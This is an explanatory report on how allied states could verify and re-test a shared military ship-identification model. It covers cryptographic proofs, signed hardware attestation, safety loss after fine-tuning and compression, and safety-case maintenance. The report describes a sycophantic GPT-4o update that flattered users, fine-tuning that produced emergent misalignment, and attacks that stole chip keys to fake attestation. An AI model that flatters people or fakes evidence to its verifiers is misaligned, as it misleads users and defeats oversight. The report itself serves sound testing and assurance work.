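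Most of the saving comes from the shorter training. The computation for each step doesn't fall by a factor of 128, because every recording still has to pass through the whole model. If proving takes 200 seconds per recording, 10,000 recordings take about 23 days on one chip, or one day on 23 chips. New commitments at every step could more than double that time. If the company in state A trained its base model on 2 trillion tokens, in examples of 1,000 tokens each, proving that training at the same rate would take 4 × 10¹¹ seconds, or nearly 13,000 years on one chip, even if each step took no longer to prove than a step of adapter training.

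The adapter also has a simpler history than the base model. Its training started from a finished file with a known hash and used data that state B collected itself, while the base model's training started from random weights and used an enormous collection of web pages.

State C would therefore get a strong proof about a small part of the system. It would know that state B used exactly the recordings behind the published fingerprint, but not whether those recordings were clean. It would learn nothing about the photographs and web pages used to train the weights underneath the adapter.

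### Chips that sign what they ran

Secure hardware can cover much larger calculations because it performs them in the ordinary way and signs a record of them. This kind of attestation works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key and certifies the matching public key.
2. The chip hashes the software loaded into a protected area, which is designed to keep out even the computer's owner.
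3. That software hashes the starting weights and the data, trains the model, and hashes the result. On an aircraft, it would simply hash the weights it loads.
4. The verifier sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the hashes, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.

The verifier then compares the hashes with its list of approved ones, which would expose last year's Shipwatch on an aircraft.

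NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a protected mode that slows it somewhat, according to Srivastava and colleagues. Even so, Xia and colleagues describe secure hardware as fast compared with proofs. The maximum model size depends mainly on how much protected memory the chips have.

The verifier has to trust the manufacturer and the software in the protected area. It also has to trust that nobody has stolen a key, because an attacker with the key from a single chip can sign false reports. Researchers have extracted such keys from Intel processors. In 2018, the Foreshadow attack exploited a design flaw, and Intel responded with security updates and replacement keys. In 2025, the TEE.fail attack used a device placed between the processor and its memory, and the researchers also used stolen keys to fake evidence from NVIDIA's protected mode. Intel and AMD replied that their protections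 are not designed to stop this kind of physical attack.

That reply doesn't help much if the integrator trains Shipwatch on servers in its own building, because state B wants to check the integrator, which has plenty of time alone with the machines. Secure chips are more convincing on state B's own aircraft, where state B controls access and mainly wants to catch mistakes. For training, the two states could have their own guards watch the servers. Akgül and colleagues suggest using secure chips to control access to data and settings, and a zero-knowledge proof for the calculation.

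| Method | Who sees the secrets | What the verifier must trust | Cost | Largest model reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating segments | The verifier | The random sample and the tolerance for differences | 1.3% extra computing for Choi and colleagues' basic tests; 14.3% for OVIG | 1 billion weights for Choi and colleagues; Su and colleagues used Qwen3 |
| Repeating everything | The auditors | At least one auditor | A second, slower training run | 117 million weights |
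| Zero-knowledge proof | Nobody, though the model's design may be revealed | The cryptography and the checking software | About 1,000 times the training step | 13 billion weights, for adapters |
| Secure hardware | Nobody, if the protection holds | The manufacturer, the software and the physical security | Some loss of speed | Depends on the chips |

### The comparison with missile inspections

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the similar SS-25. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the two as identical from the outside, while Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* says they shared an identical first stage. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz argue that military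 AI has no equivalent, because no physical measurement can reveal in advance that a model will do something harmful. They also say that research into models' internal workings is not yet mature enough to produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

They are right about behaviour, but the missile inspectors had an easier question to answer. They used neutron measurements to identify which missile was present, and did not have to predict what its commanders would do with it. The equivalent task for a model is to identify which file is present. If the inspector can hash the file, the hash identifies it more precisely than any neutron detector can identify a missile.

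Confirming that the model inspectors examine is the one the state uses is much harder. A state can show inspectors one model while running another, whereas a missile can't be in two places. In missile inspections, the inspectors also take the neutron readings themselves, but a hash of a running model usually comes from a computer that the inspected state controls. A secure chip is the closest equivalent to the neutron detector, but it sits in a building that the inspected state controls.

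Even the missile inspectors could not enter former missile plants or look inside the trucks leaving them, though they could weigh and scan the trucks, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The treaty also had no provision for monitoring warheads. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) explains that arms control treaties have focused on missiles and other delivery systems because they are relatively easy to observe.

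Fujimoto and Benz suggest measuring something observable for AI too, namely the computing power states use to develop military systems. This might reveal a large secret training run but would probably miss a small round of fine-tuning on a data broker's pictures.

### Checks between allies

Rivals have to assume that the other side may be cheating when they design checks, and they reveal as little as possible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) names political will and the loss of privacy as likely barriers to inspecting military production sites. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that data centre inspectors could protect trade secrets by looking only at randomly chosen chips or racks.

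Allies can examine a supplier much more closely than rivals can. State A could let state B's engineers visit the integrator, and both states could approve the same auditor. If the integrator refused, they could stop buying its product. Fujimoto and Benz want rival states to agree on which weights, code, training data and logs inspectors may see, and allies can write such a list into a contract. Allies are also mostly guarding against careless records and suppliers cutting corners, rather than a government determined to deceive them. Repeating the training therefore suits allies better than rivals, as it requires a trusted outsider but no exotic mathematics.

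Members of an alliance still need secrecy. The integrator may fear that an auditor will pass its methods to a competitor in state B. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) notes that commercial concerns can make developers reluctant to reveal their training records and weights. State A's navy may have classified photographs that it cannot show to every ally. The company behind the base model may have no contract with either ministry, so neither can order it to cooperate.

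Choi and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the trainer and the verifier use a group of computers that both trust, with no outside connection. For Shipwatch, state A could host these computers, and the integrator could bring its weights and photographs. An auditor cleared by both states would repeat the fine-tuning there, and only the result and the hashes would leave the site.

The integrator can offer this only if it recorded the order of the photographs, the random seeds, the settings and the rounding decisions during training. The two states therefore need to put this requirement in the contract before training starts.

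## How much do updates and adaptations change a model's behaviour?

Even with a perfect proof of how the integrator trained Shipwatch, State B could find out how the training changed the model's answers only by testing it. Researchers have measured the effects of fine-tuning, compression, new versions and new software, and their results range from almost no change to an update that lost more than half of the old model's right answers.

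### New errors behind a better average

Suppose the integrator updates Shipwatch, and state B tests both versions on the same 1,000 images. The old version identifies 950 ships correctly and the new one 955, so the release notes can honestly report an improvement. State B then compares the two versions image by image:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 930 | 20 |
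| **Old version wrong** | 25 | 25 |

The update corrected 25 errors and introduced 20 new ones. Each new error is a negative flip, a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. The negative flip rate is usually the share of the old version's correct answers that became errors, which here is 20/950, or 2.1%.

The two averages alone could not have shown this. The old version made 50 errors and the new one made 45. The new version could have corrected five errors and introduced no negative flips, or it could equally have corrected all 50 and introduced 45 negative flips, so that every remaining error was new.

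The improvement may be due to chance. The update changed the result for 45 images, correcting 25 and introducing errors in 20. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least this uneven would occur more than half the time. An officer can still look at the 20 images with new errors. If they all show the same class of fast patrol boat, the update may have made Shipwatch worse at the task its crews care about most.

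### Fine-tuning

Developers train most commercial language models to refuse harmful requests, and later fine-tuning can accidentally weaken that training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two leading models on ordinary data with no harmful content, then gave them 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5. After one pass through Alpaca, a common set of instructions and answers, the share of answers with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat.

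One of their experiments comes closer to Shipwatch. They trained the Llama model on a data set that teaches a language model to answer questions about images, and its rate rose from 0% to 18.8%. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data helped only partly. With 250 to 1,000 such examples added to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was still around 20%.

Those models are now old, but the problem persists in newer ones. *RefusalGuard* (2026), one of several projects that tried to fix it, reports that fine-tuning Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems substantially reduced their safety, though by less than training on harmful data did. A modified training method, designed to protect the internal patterns involved in refusing, preserved safety much better and still gave competitive results in mathematics.

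The measured loss of safety can depend on the test. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of publicly released models whose results varied between safety benchmarks, even within one model family, and therefore recommends using several. It also warns against relying too heavily on refusal rates, because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly.

Even repeating the same fine-tuning can give a different result. For *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council trained adapters for two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. They ran each training five times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. Fine-tuning on two standard data sets always made the models more willing to fulfil a set of 440 unsafe requests,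 but the size of the increase depended partly on the seed. In the most extreme case, two Llama models trained with the same data and settings fulfilled 73% and 82% of the requests.

Some of that gap may come from randomness in the answers, since scores also varied when Fraser and colleagues tested a single model repeatedly. Still, if state B retrained its infrared adapter on the same recordings, the new adapter might not behave like the old one.

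In the same experiments, fine-tuning did far less harm when Fraser and colleagues replaced the answers in the training data with answers the Llama model had written itself. After one pass through one of the data sets, the model was even slightly safer than before fine-tuning. This suggests that most of the damage comes from the new content rather than from training an adapter on a compressed model.

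Narrow training can also change behaviour far outside its subject. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes how other researchers produced the same effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. Such a model may still refuse directly harmful requests, so a standard refusal test could miss the problem.

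A rank-1 adapter was enough. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, it would hold only 8,192 numbers, a sixteenth of what state B's adapter holds for each table. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect varied from one test question to another, and that the model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning helped to predict how badly it would answer afterwards.

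The training data in these experiments had its effect without a hidden trigger, but it was bad in itself, so the experiments don't show that correctly labelled ship photographs would have such an effect. They give more reason to worry about the data broker's pictures, whose labels nobody in either ministry has checked.

### Compression

State A tested Shipwatch with 16-bit weights, but state B's aircraft carries 4-bit weights. Engineers often justify such a step by showing that the average score barely changed. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared models compressed in six ways with the 16-bit originals on seven sets of questions. Accuracy changed by no more than 2%, but up to 13.6% of the answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

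The number of bits a method uses is a poor guide to how much it changes a model's answers. One of the six methods, which stored the weights in 8 bits, caused a negligible number of flips. Another 8-bit method, which also rounds the numbers the model computes as it runs, changed 36.4% of the right answers the model Yi-34B gave on a broad exam-style test, while three 4-bit methods changed between 3.4% and 6.0%.

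The gains and losses nearly cancel out, which is surprising because a right answer to a multiple-choice question can change to any of three wrong options, while a wrong answer has only one right option to change to. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the model's lead, which is the gap in probability between its first and second choices. For the largest Llama 2 model, the average lead on the exam-style test was 0.758 when the answer was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. Rounding errors can overturn a small lead more easily, so they change a larger share of the wrong answers. With one 4-bit method, 13.2% of that model's wrong answers changed, compared with 5.0% of its right ones. A third or more of the changed wrong answers became right.

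This also explains why difficult questions produced more flips than easy ones, and state B therefore has reason to look closely at its hardest images. Compression probably won't change Shipwatch's identification of a large steel ferry in good light, but it may change that of a small wooden boat in haze, which had only a narrow lead before compression.

A supplier could help by publishing how much compression changed the model's probabilities, but the usual statistic for this is hard to interpret. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared several statistics across 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open-weight models, looking for one that would indicate how often a copy's most probable token differed from the original's.

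The best measure was total variation, which is half the sum of all the changes in probability. Suppose the original Shipwatch gives a ship a 48% chance of being a frigate, 42% a trawler and 10% a ferry, and the compressed copy gives 44%, 46% and 10%. The total variation is ½ × (0.04 + 0.04 + 0), or 0.04, and the first choice has changed from frigate to trawler. A shift of that size would usually leave the first choice the same. But over many choices, the share that changed was almost equal to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05, so an average of 0.04 would mean that about 4% of the first choices had changed.

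Reports more often give the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. If a disturbance has size ε, the leads between options change in proportion to ε, while the KL divergence grows with ε². The number of changed choices therefore grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. A supplier that reports a 100-fold reduction in KL divergence has probably reduced the number of changed choices only about 10-fold.

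Comparing figures from different reports is riskier still. Felicio compared compressed copies of different models on different texts, counting only pairs whose rates of changed choices differed by at least 10%. The copy with the lower KL divergence had changed more choices in 11% of these pairs, and the copy with the lower total variation had changed more in 1%.

State B can calculate total variation without knowing the right answers, so it could use thousands of unlabelled photographs from its own patrols. It would need both sets of weights, or state A's help in running the 16-bit version. Felicio's experiments used text, and most of them simulated the compression, so the two states should first confirm the ratio on ship photographs. They could not tell from total variation whether a change made the model better or worse. The calculation is unnecessary for the most extreme compression, because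 at least 94% of the choices changed when Felicio rounded the weights to 2 bits.

### New versions from the supplier

A supplier that serves a model over a network can change the model without changing its name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy in telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 became much more accurate.

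That fall does not prove that GPT-4 had become worse at mathematics. A model that gives the same answer to every yes-or-no question scores 50% if half the correct answers are yes, so a shift towards one answer can lower a model's score even if its ability has not changed. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when told to. Whether or not the model had lost ability, a customer who had built a product around that instruction would have been worse off.

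Most updates raise the average, but they also lose some answers that the old version got right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted the losses in real updates of open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion weights. These results show the range:

| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
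| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | School mathematics | +3.1 | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Short programs | +2.2 | 26 of 257 (10.1%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | Difficult exam questions | +14.2 | 217 of 880 (24.7%) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Difficult exam questions | −0.6 | 277 of 951 (29.1%) |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | Competition mathematics | +1.8 | 248 of 449 (55.2%) |

The highest rates need careful interpretation because some of the old Llama model's right answers were presumably lucky guesses, which a new version would not reliably repeat. The exam questions have up to ten options, and the old model answered less than a third of them correctly. The old Qwen model got about nine in ten of the school mathematics problems right, and the new version got few of those wrong. Shipwatch is more like the Qwen case, and the 2.1% in the vessel example is close to the rate Sheng and Lu measured for Qwen on those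 problems.

They also looked for a warning sign of likely negative flips, so that a system could send those cases to the old version. The new model's own confidence was useful for multiple-choice questions but less so for programs, and no sign worked everywhere. Of three trials that sent 10% of cases to the old model, only one clearly improved accuracy, because the old model got some cases wrong that the new one would have got right.

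A single run of each version can also mislead. To avoid this, Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked four models the same 2,000 exam questions ten times each, letting them pick their words partly at random. A question counted as reliably changed only if the number of right answers out of ten differed between versions by at least two, which is more than this randomness would normally produce.

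Between Llama 3 and 3.1, performance showed no reliable change on 79% of the questions, improved on 11.0% and worsened on 10.3%. Between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, it showed no reliable change on 72%, improved on 15.3% and worsened on 12.7%. The averages rose by only 1.6 and 2.8 points, respectively. The losses varied by subject, with declines outnumbering improvements in physics for the Llama update and in law for the Qwen update. The evidence for Qwen is weaker, since Cacioli found that randomly swapping the version labels could produce as many declines as the real update.

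Cacioli then checked what an ordinary test with one answer per question would have found for the Llama pair. That test flagged 329 changes, of which 83 (25%) were not reliable, and missed 179 of the 425 reliable ones (42%). Some of the 20 new errors in the vessel example could therefore be noise, and a test of this kind could have missed other images on which Shipwatch had become less dependable.

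A supplier can also miss a change because none of its tests measures it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

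The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. Engineers changed the model's written instructions that night, which reduced much of the harm without changing the weights, and spent about 24 hours from Monday restoring the previous version. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

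In a military headquarters, the same fault could lead Shipwatch to confirm an officer's mistake instead of correcting it. For example, it might agree when an officer looking at a minesweeper asks, "That's a trawler, isn't it?" To test for this, State B could ask about each of its 1,000 images again, this time with a wrong suggestion in the question, and count how often the new version agrees with the suggestion. Neutral questions would not reveal the fault.

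### The same weights in different software

A model's answers can change even when its weights and instructions stay the same. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes an experiment with a large Qwen3 model set to always choose the most probable token, which in theory should produce the same answer to the same request every time. The researchers asked it 1,000 times to write about the physicist Richard Feynman and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

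The cause was how busy the server was. An inference server handles several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which a chip adds numbers. The resulting rounding differences can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that token.

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. The new calculations were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the SGLang inference software has since built on this work. The slower mode may take too long for an aircraft that must identify ships quickly, but state A could use it at its test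 centre.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the chips affect a model's output, as batch size does. The effect is strongest in reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, because a tiny early difference can lead to a different line of reasoning. This kind of divergence is much less likely in a one-word answer such as "trawler" than in a page-long intelligence summary.

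Software faults can do far more damage than rounding. In August and September 2025, three overlapping bugs made the answers of Anthropic's Claude models intermittently worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives the details:

- From 5 August, the company's system sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. A routine change in how the system shared out work raised the figure to 16% in the worst hour.
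- On 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers caused the models to produce occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in computer code.
- A change in late August exposed an older bug in a compiler, the program that translates the model's calculations into instructions for the chip. The software sometimes discarded the most probable next token, but only with certain batch sizes and settings. An earlier workaround had hidden the bug, and engineers removed it because they thought they had fixed the cause.

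Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The compiler bug could also make the same request succeed once and fail the next time. Users noticed the decline before the company understood the cause, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that would have helped them find it.

The effect of the bugs also depended on where a customer bought access. The first bug affected up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own service, but at most 0.18% on Amazon's and less than 0.0004% on Google's. The second did not affect Amazon's or Google's service. Two allies using Claude Sonnet 4 through different providers at the same time could have received answers of different quality without being able to see why.

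A short test can miss such a fault as easily as it can miss a rarely used substitute model. If a bug affects 0.8% of requests at random, a test of 100 requests has a 45% chance of missing it. The real chance may have been higher, because Anthropic's system tended to keep sending a user's follow-up requests to the same kind of server, so a tester who started on a healthy server might have kept reaching healthy ones.

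Shipwatch's link to the ship register can also change on its own. A new search program might find more of the right entries overall but miss some that the old one found. *RAGFlip* (2026) proposes counting negative flips for each query when one search component replaces another, instead of relying on the average quality of the results.

State B can separate the effect of an update from ordinary variation by measuring how much the old version's results change between runs. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of compressed decision models, does this by rerunning the uncompressed model with different batch sizes and with the test items in a different order. If state B ran the old Shipwatch twice in this way and four of its 1,000 results changed between right and wrong, ordinary variation could explain only a few of the 45 changes that appeared with the new version.

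### Military, imaging and decision-support tasks

None of these experiments tested a military system. The closest evidence comes from medicine and image recognition, and it is mixed even on whether adaptation makes a model safer or less safe.

*JMedEthicBench* (2026) tested medical safety in Japanese conversations and compared two Qwen3 models with versions fine-tuned for medicine. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger one. The larger model's score fell further, which suggests that size does not prevent this decline.

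A broader comparison found that medical models were not consistently safer or less safe than general-purpose ones. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares 14 medical language models with their general-purpose counterparts at controlling a robot that looks after patients. Seven of the medical models committed fewer safety violations. The medical models' average violation rate was 3.4 points lower, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their counterparts, and three other families were less safe. In Google's MedGemma family, the smaller model did worse than its counterpart and the larger one did better.

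For image recognition, *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that negative flips are most likely when an update adds new categories. This could easily happen to Shipwatch if the integrator taught it to recognise uncrewed surface vessels. It might then assign some small patrol boats that it used to label correctly to the new category. An update can change even answers that the old version gave with high confidence.

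State B therefore can't apply a negative flip rate from the literature to Shipwatch. The measured rates differ by a factor of more than 20 even among updates of similar language models, and the safety tests mostly count refusals, which matter little for a system that names ships. A ministry might want fewer refusals from some models, since an intelligence analyst has good reason to ask how a naval mine works.

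A closer equivalent for Shipwatch is the instruction to answer "unknown" when the type of vessel is uncertain. If a new version follows this instruction less often, some of its extra guesses will be right, so the number of correct identifications may go up, but the crew would also see more confident mistakes. State B can test for this with photographs too blurred for any expert to identify, counting how many each version names instead of answering "unknown".

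## When does a change cancel earlier test results?

State B cannot rerun all its tests whenever a clerk edits the ship register, but if it never reruns them, it may fly with a system that nobody has tested. To decide which earlier results still count after a change, it needs to know what each result depended on.

### What a test result covers

A test result applies to one configuration in one range of conditions. State A's 94%, for instance, came from testing the 16-bit weights on photographs of its own waters. Anyone who quotes that figure for a different configuration or other waters needs an argument that the difference does not matter. Jaradat, Graydon and Bate (2014) point out in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* that changes to a system's design, operation or surroundings can invalidate evidence. A result can therefore go out of date even if no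 file changes, for example when smugglers start using a new type of boat.

Engineers can often predict how a system will behave between the points they have tested. If a steel beam sags 2 centimetres under 10 tonnes and 4 under 20, they can predict about 3 under 15 without a test, because they have a theory of how steel bends. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* explains that comprehensive testing of a complicated system relies on such predictions, and that machine learning lacks the theory to make them. In the compression experiments, one 8-bit method changed far more answers than three 4-bit methods did, so good results at 16 bits and 4 bits would not have justified assuming good results at 8.

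State B holds Shipwatch's file of weights, which changes only when somebody replaces it, so the same page goes too far for Shipwatch when it calls fixed configurations for testing "a thing of the past". *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes the narrower and more defensible point that an owner may be unable to freeze a configuration that depends on another company's model.

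### Making the dependence visible

An assurance case is a structured argument that links evidence to a claim about a system. Engineers usually call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) quotes the analyst D. M. Tate, who says that testing "produces the evidence that completes the needed assurance arguments". On that view, a test report is of little use until someone writes down the argument it supports.

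Suppose the error that worries state A most is Shipwatch labelling a civilian ship as a warship, and the ministry will accept this in at most 1% of photographs. Part of its assurance case might look like this:

| Label | Kind of element | Content |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Main claim | At state A's coastal stations, at most 1% of photographs lead to a false warship report |
| C1 | Context of G1 | The 16-bit weights, the integrator's instructions and release 5.3 of the inference software |
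| C2 | Context of G1 | Ordinary traffic in state A's waters, seen by the coastal cameras |
| G2 | Claim supporting G1 | The model gives a false warship label in at most 0.1% of photographs |
| E2 | Evidence for G2 | No false warship label in 3,000 randomly chosen photographs |
| G3 | Claim supporting G1 | Operators catch most false warship labels before anyone acts on them |
| E3 | Evidence for G3 | Records from an exercise with Shipwatch |

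The weights have their own entry here, C1, whereas a test report might mention them in an appendix or leave them out. Everything below G1 depends on C1. An officer in state B who compares C1 and C2 with the aircraft will find that neither matches.

### Tracing a change through the argument

Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, set out a method for assessing how a change affects a safety case. They had found, partly from talking to safety engineers at Rolls-Royce, that standards required people to keep safety cases up to date but gave little advice on how. Many safety cases were long and left their assumptions unstated, so engineers could easily miss the indirect effects of a change.

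Their method has a damage phase (steps 1 to 3) and a recovery phase (steps 4 and 5). For state B's compressed weights, it would go like this:

1. Recognise the challenge. Somebody has to notice that the aircraft carries the 4-bit file.
2. Express it as a challenge to a particular element of the case, here C1.
3. Follow the links to find every claim that might no longer hold.
4. Decide how to repair the argument.
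5. Make the repair, starting with the highest damaged claim and working down until every claim rests on evidence again.

The rules for step 3 depend on what has changed. A challenge to a piece of evidence casts doubt on the claims above it. If half of the 3,000 photographs turned out to be duplicates, E2 would be in doubt, then G2, then G1, but the operators' exercise records would be unaffected. A challenge to context casts doubt on the claims below it as well, because they inherit that context. Changing the weights therefore puts G1, G2, G3 and both pieces of evidence in question, including the exercise records, since the operators practised on the old model's mistakes.

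These rules identify only potential damage, and they are designed to flag too much rather than too little. An engineer then decides which of the flagged elements need work. Kelly and McDermid advise writing down the reason for each "no impact" decision. Otherwise a later reader cannot tell whether somebody considered G3 and found it sound, or forgot about it.

For step 4, they suggest asking whether the engineers can weaken the requirement, restrict the context or find more evidence. State B could accept false reports in 2% of photographs, use Shipwatch only in daylight, or run new tests on the 4-bit weights. The repair may cause problems elsewhere. If state B restricted Shipwatch to daylight, its crews would have to identify ships at night by other methods, and the ministry would need evidence for those methods too.

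The method can also miss links between pieces of evidence if the diagram does not show those links. Suppose the integrator set the threshold at which Shipwatch outputs "unknown" by studying the old model's probabilities. New weights may make that threshold wrong, but following the links will not reveal the problem if nobody recorded the connection.

A literature review, *Safety Case Maintenance*, found that industry still did this work by hand, which was expensive and prone to error, and that the methods researchers had proposed flagged too many elements as affected. One such method, described in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025), marks each element "reuse", "recheck" or "revise". It finds every element that a change affects, but also flags some that are fine. The paper proposes giving arguments a precise formal meaning so that a program can make finer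 distinctions. Rechecking an unaffected element is safer than missing an affected one, but a ministry that has to recheck everything after every small update may stop rechecking altogether.

### Assurance cases for models that keep changing

*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) says that traditional assurance cases assume a fairly stable system, fairly stable evidence, and changes managed by people. AI can undermine all three assumptions, because suppliers update models and instructions, AI tools may select or summarise the evidence, and changes can come too fast for anyone to revise the case by hand. The paper still uses assurance cases as one of its main tools, and recommends that they record the events that would invalidate their evidence.

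*Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, by Cârlan and colleagues, proposes a management system that partly automates revisions to a safety case. According to Lee and colleagues, the system uses "checkable safety arguments" to connect claims to live measurements, called safety performance indicators, and the paper demonstrates it on a template for cyber risks. For Shipwatch, an indicator might be the share of photographs that get the answer "unknown". If that share normally stays near 5% and jumps to 12% after an update, the system could reopen the claims that depend on it. A computer can count "unknown" answers automatically, but counting false warship labels requires knowing what the ships really were, so the claim that matters most to state A would be the hardest to monitor.

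Lee and colleagues turn the idea into a reusable pattern for updates. The main claim is that a system "remains acceptably safe" after a particular update, and four things support it:

- The developer followed a formal procedure for changes, including a way to go back to the old version.
- Tests show no statistically significant decline from the previous version.
- The live indicators stay within limits set beforehand.
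- Records show that somebody revalidated and approved the revised case.

The second support is weaker than it sounds, because a smaller test is easier to pass. If the old version makes 2 errors on 100 photographs and the new one makes 6, the number of errors has tripled, but the difference is not statistically significant by the usual 5% standard. In another of their patterns, Lee and colleagues require a non-inferiority test, in which the developer must show with a stated confidence that the new system is worse by no more than a fixed margin. State B should require this test for updates as well, because a supplier that tests on too few examples is then less likely to pass.

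*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes labeling each claim in advance with the effort needed to renew its evidence. After a change, engineers gather the reopened claims with the relevant logs and incident reports. Software repeats the low-effort checks, and the engineers review the complex or high-stakes claims themselves. The automatic checks in the paper's examples are mathematical analyses of a formal model of the system. Nobody has such a model of a ship classifier's weights, so for Shipwatch the low-effort checks would mostly be repeated tests.

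### How many trials does a new version need?

State A's claim G2 rests on 3,000 photographs without a false warship label. If a system fails at a rate *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small rates, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. With 3,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.1%.

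Now state B receives the 4-bit version. On any photograph, the new version can give a false warship label only if the old version also gave one or the two versions disagree about whether the ship is a warship. If they disagree on at most a share *d* of photographs, then

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + *d*

Engineers estimate *d* by giving both versions the same photographs and counting the disagreements. As with other trials, if *m* paired runs produce no disagreements, engineers can be 95% confident that *d* is at most about 3/*m*.

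| Paired runs, no disagreement | Upper bound on *d* | Upper bound on the new failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.11% |

State A's limit was 1%, so 300 paired runs are slightly too few to show that the model alone meets it. About 335 would be enough.

Confidence in the total is lower than in either bound. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong is up to 10%, and the total holds with at least 90% confidence. To get 95% overall, engineers can calculate each bound at 97.5%, which raises its numerator from 3 to about 3.7. The total for 3,000 original trials and 3,000 paired runs then rises from 0.2% to 0.25%.

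Like total variation, paired runs don't require known answers, so state B can use photographs of ships that no one ever identified. For photographs with known answers, testing the new version directly is better, because 3,000 trials without an error would bound its error rate at 0.1% with 95% confidence, without any reference to the old version.

Real comparisons will often produce some disagreements. One disagreement in *m* runs raises the bound on *d* to about 4.7/*m*, and five raise it to about 10.5/*m*. In the earlier example of an update to Shipwatch, 45 of 1,000 results changed between right and wrong. Disagreements at that rate would put the bound on *d* at nearly 6%, and adding 0.1% from the old tests would make almost no difference. When an update changes that many results, the old tests are almost no help in estimating rare errors in the new version.

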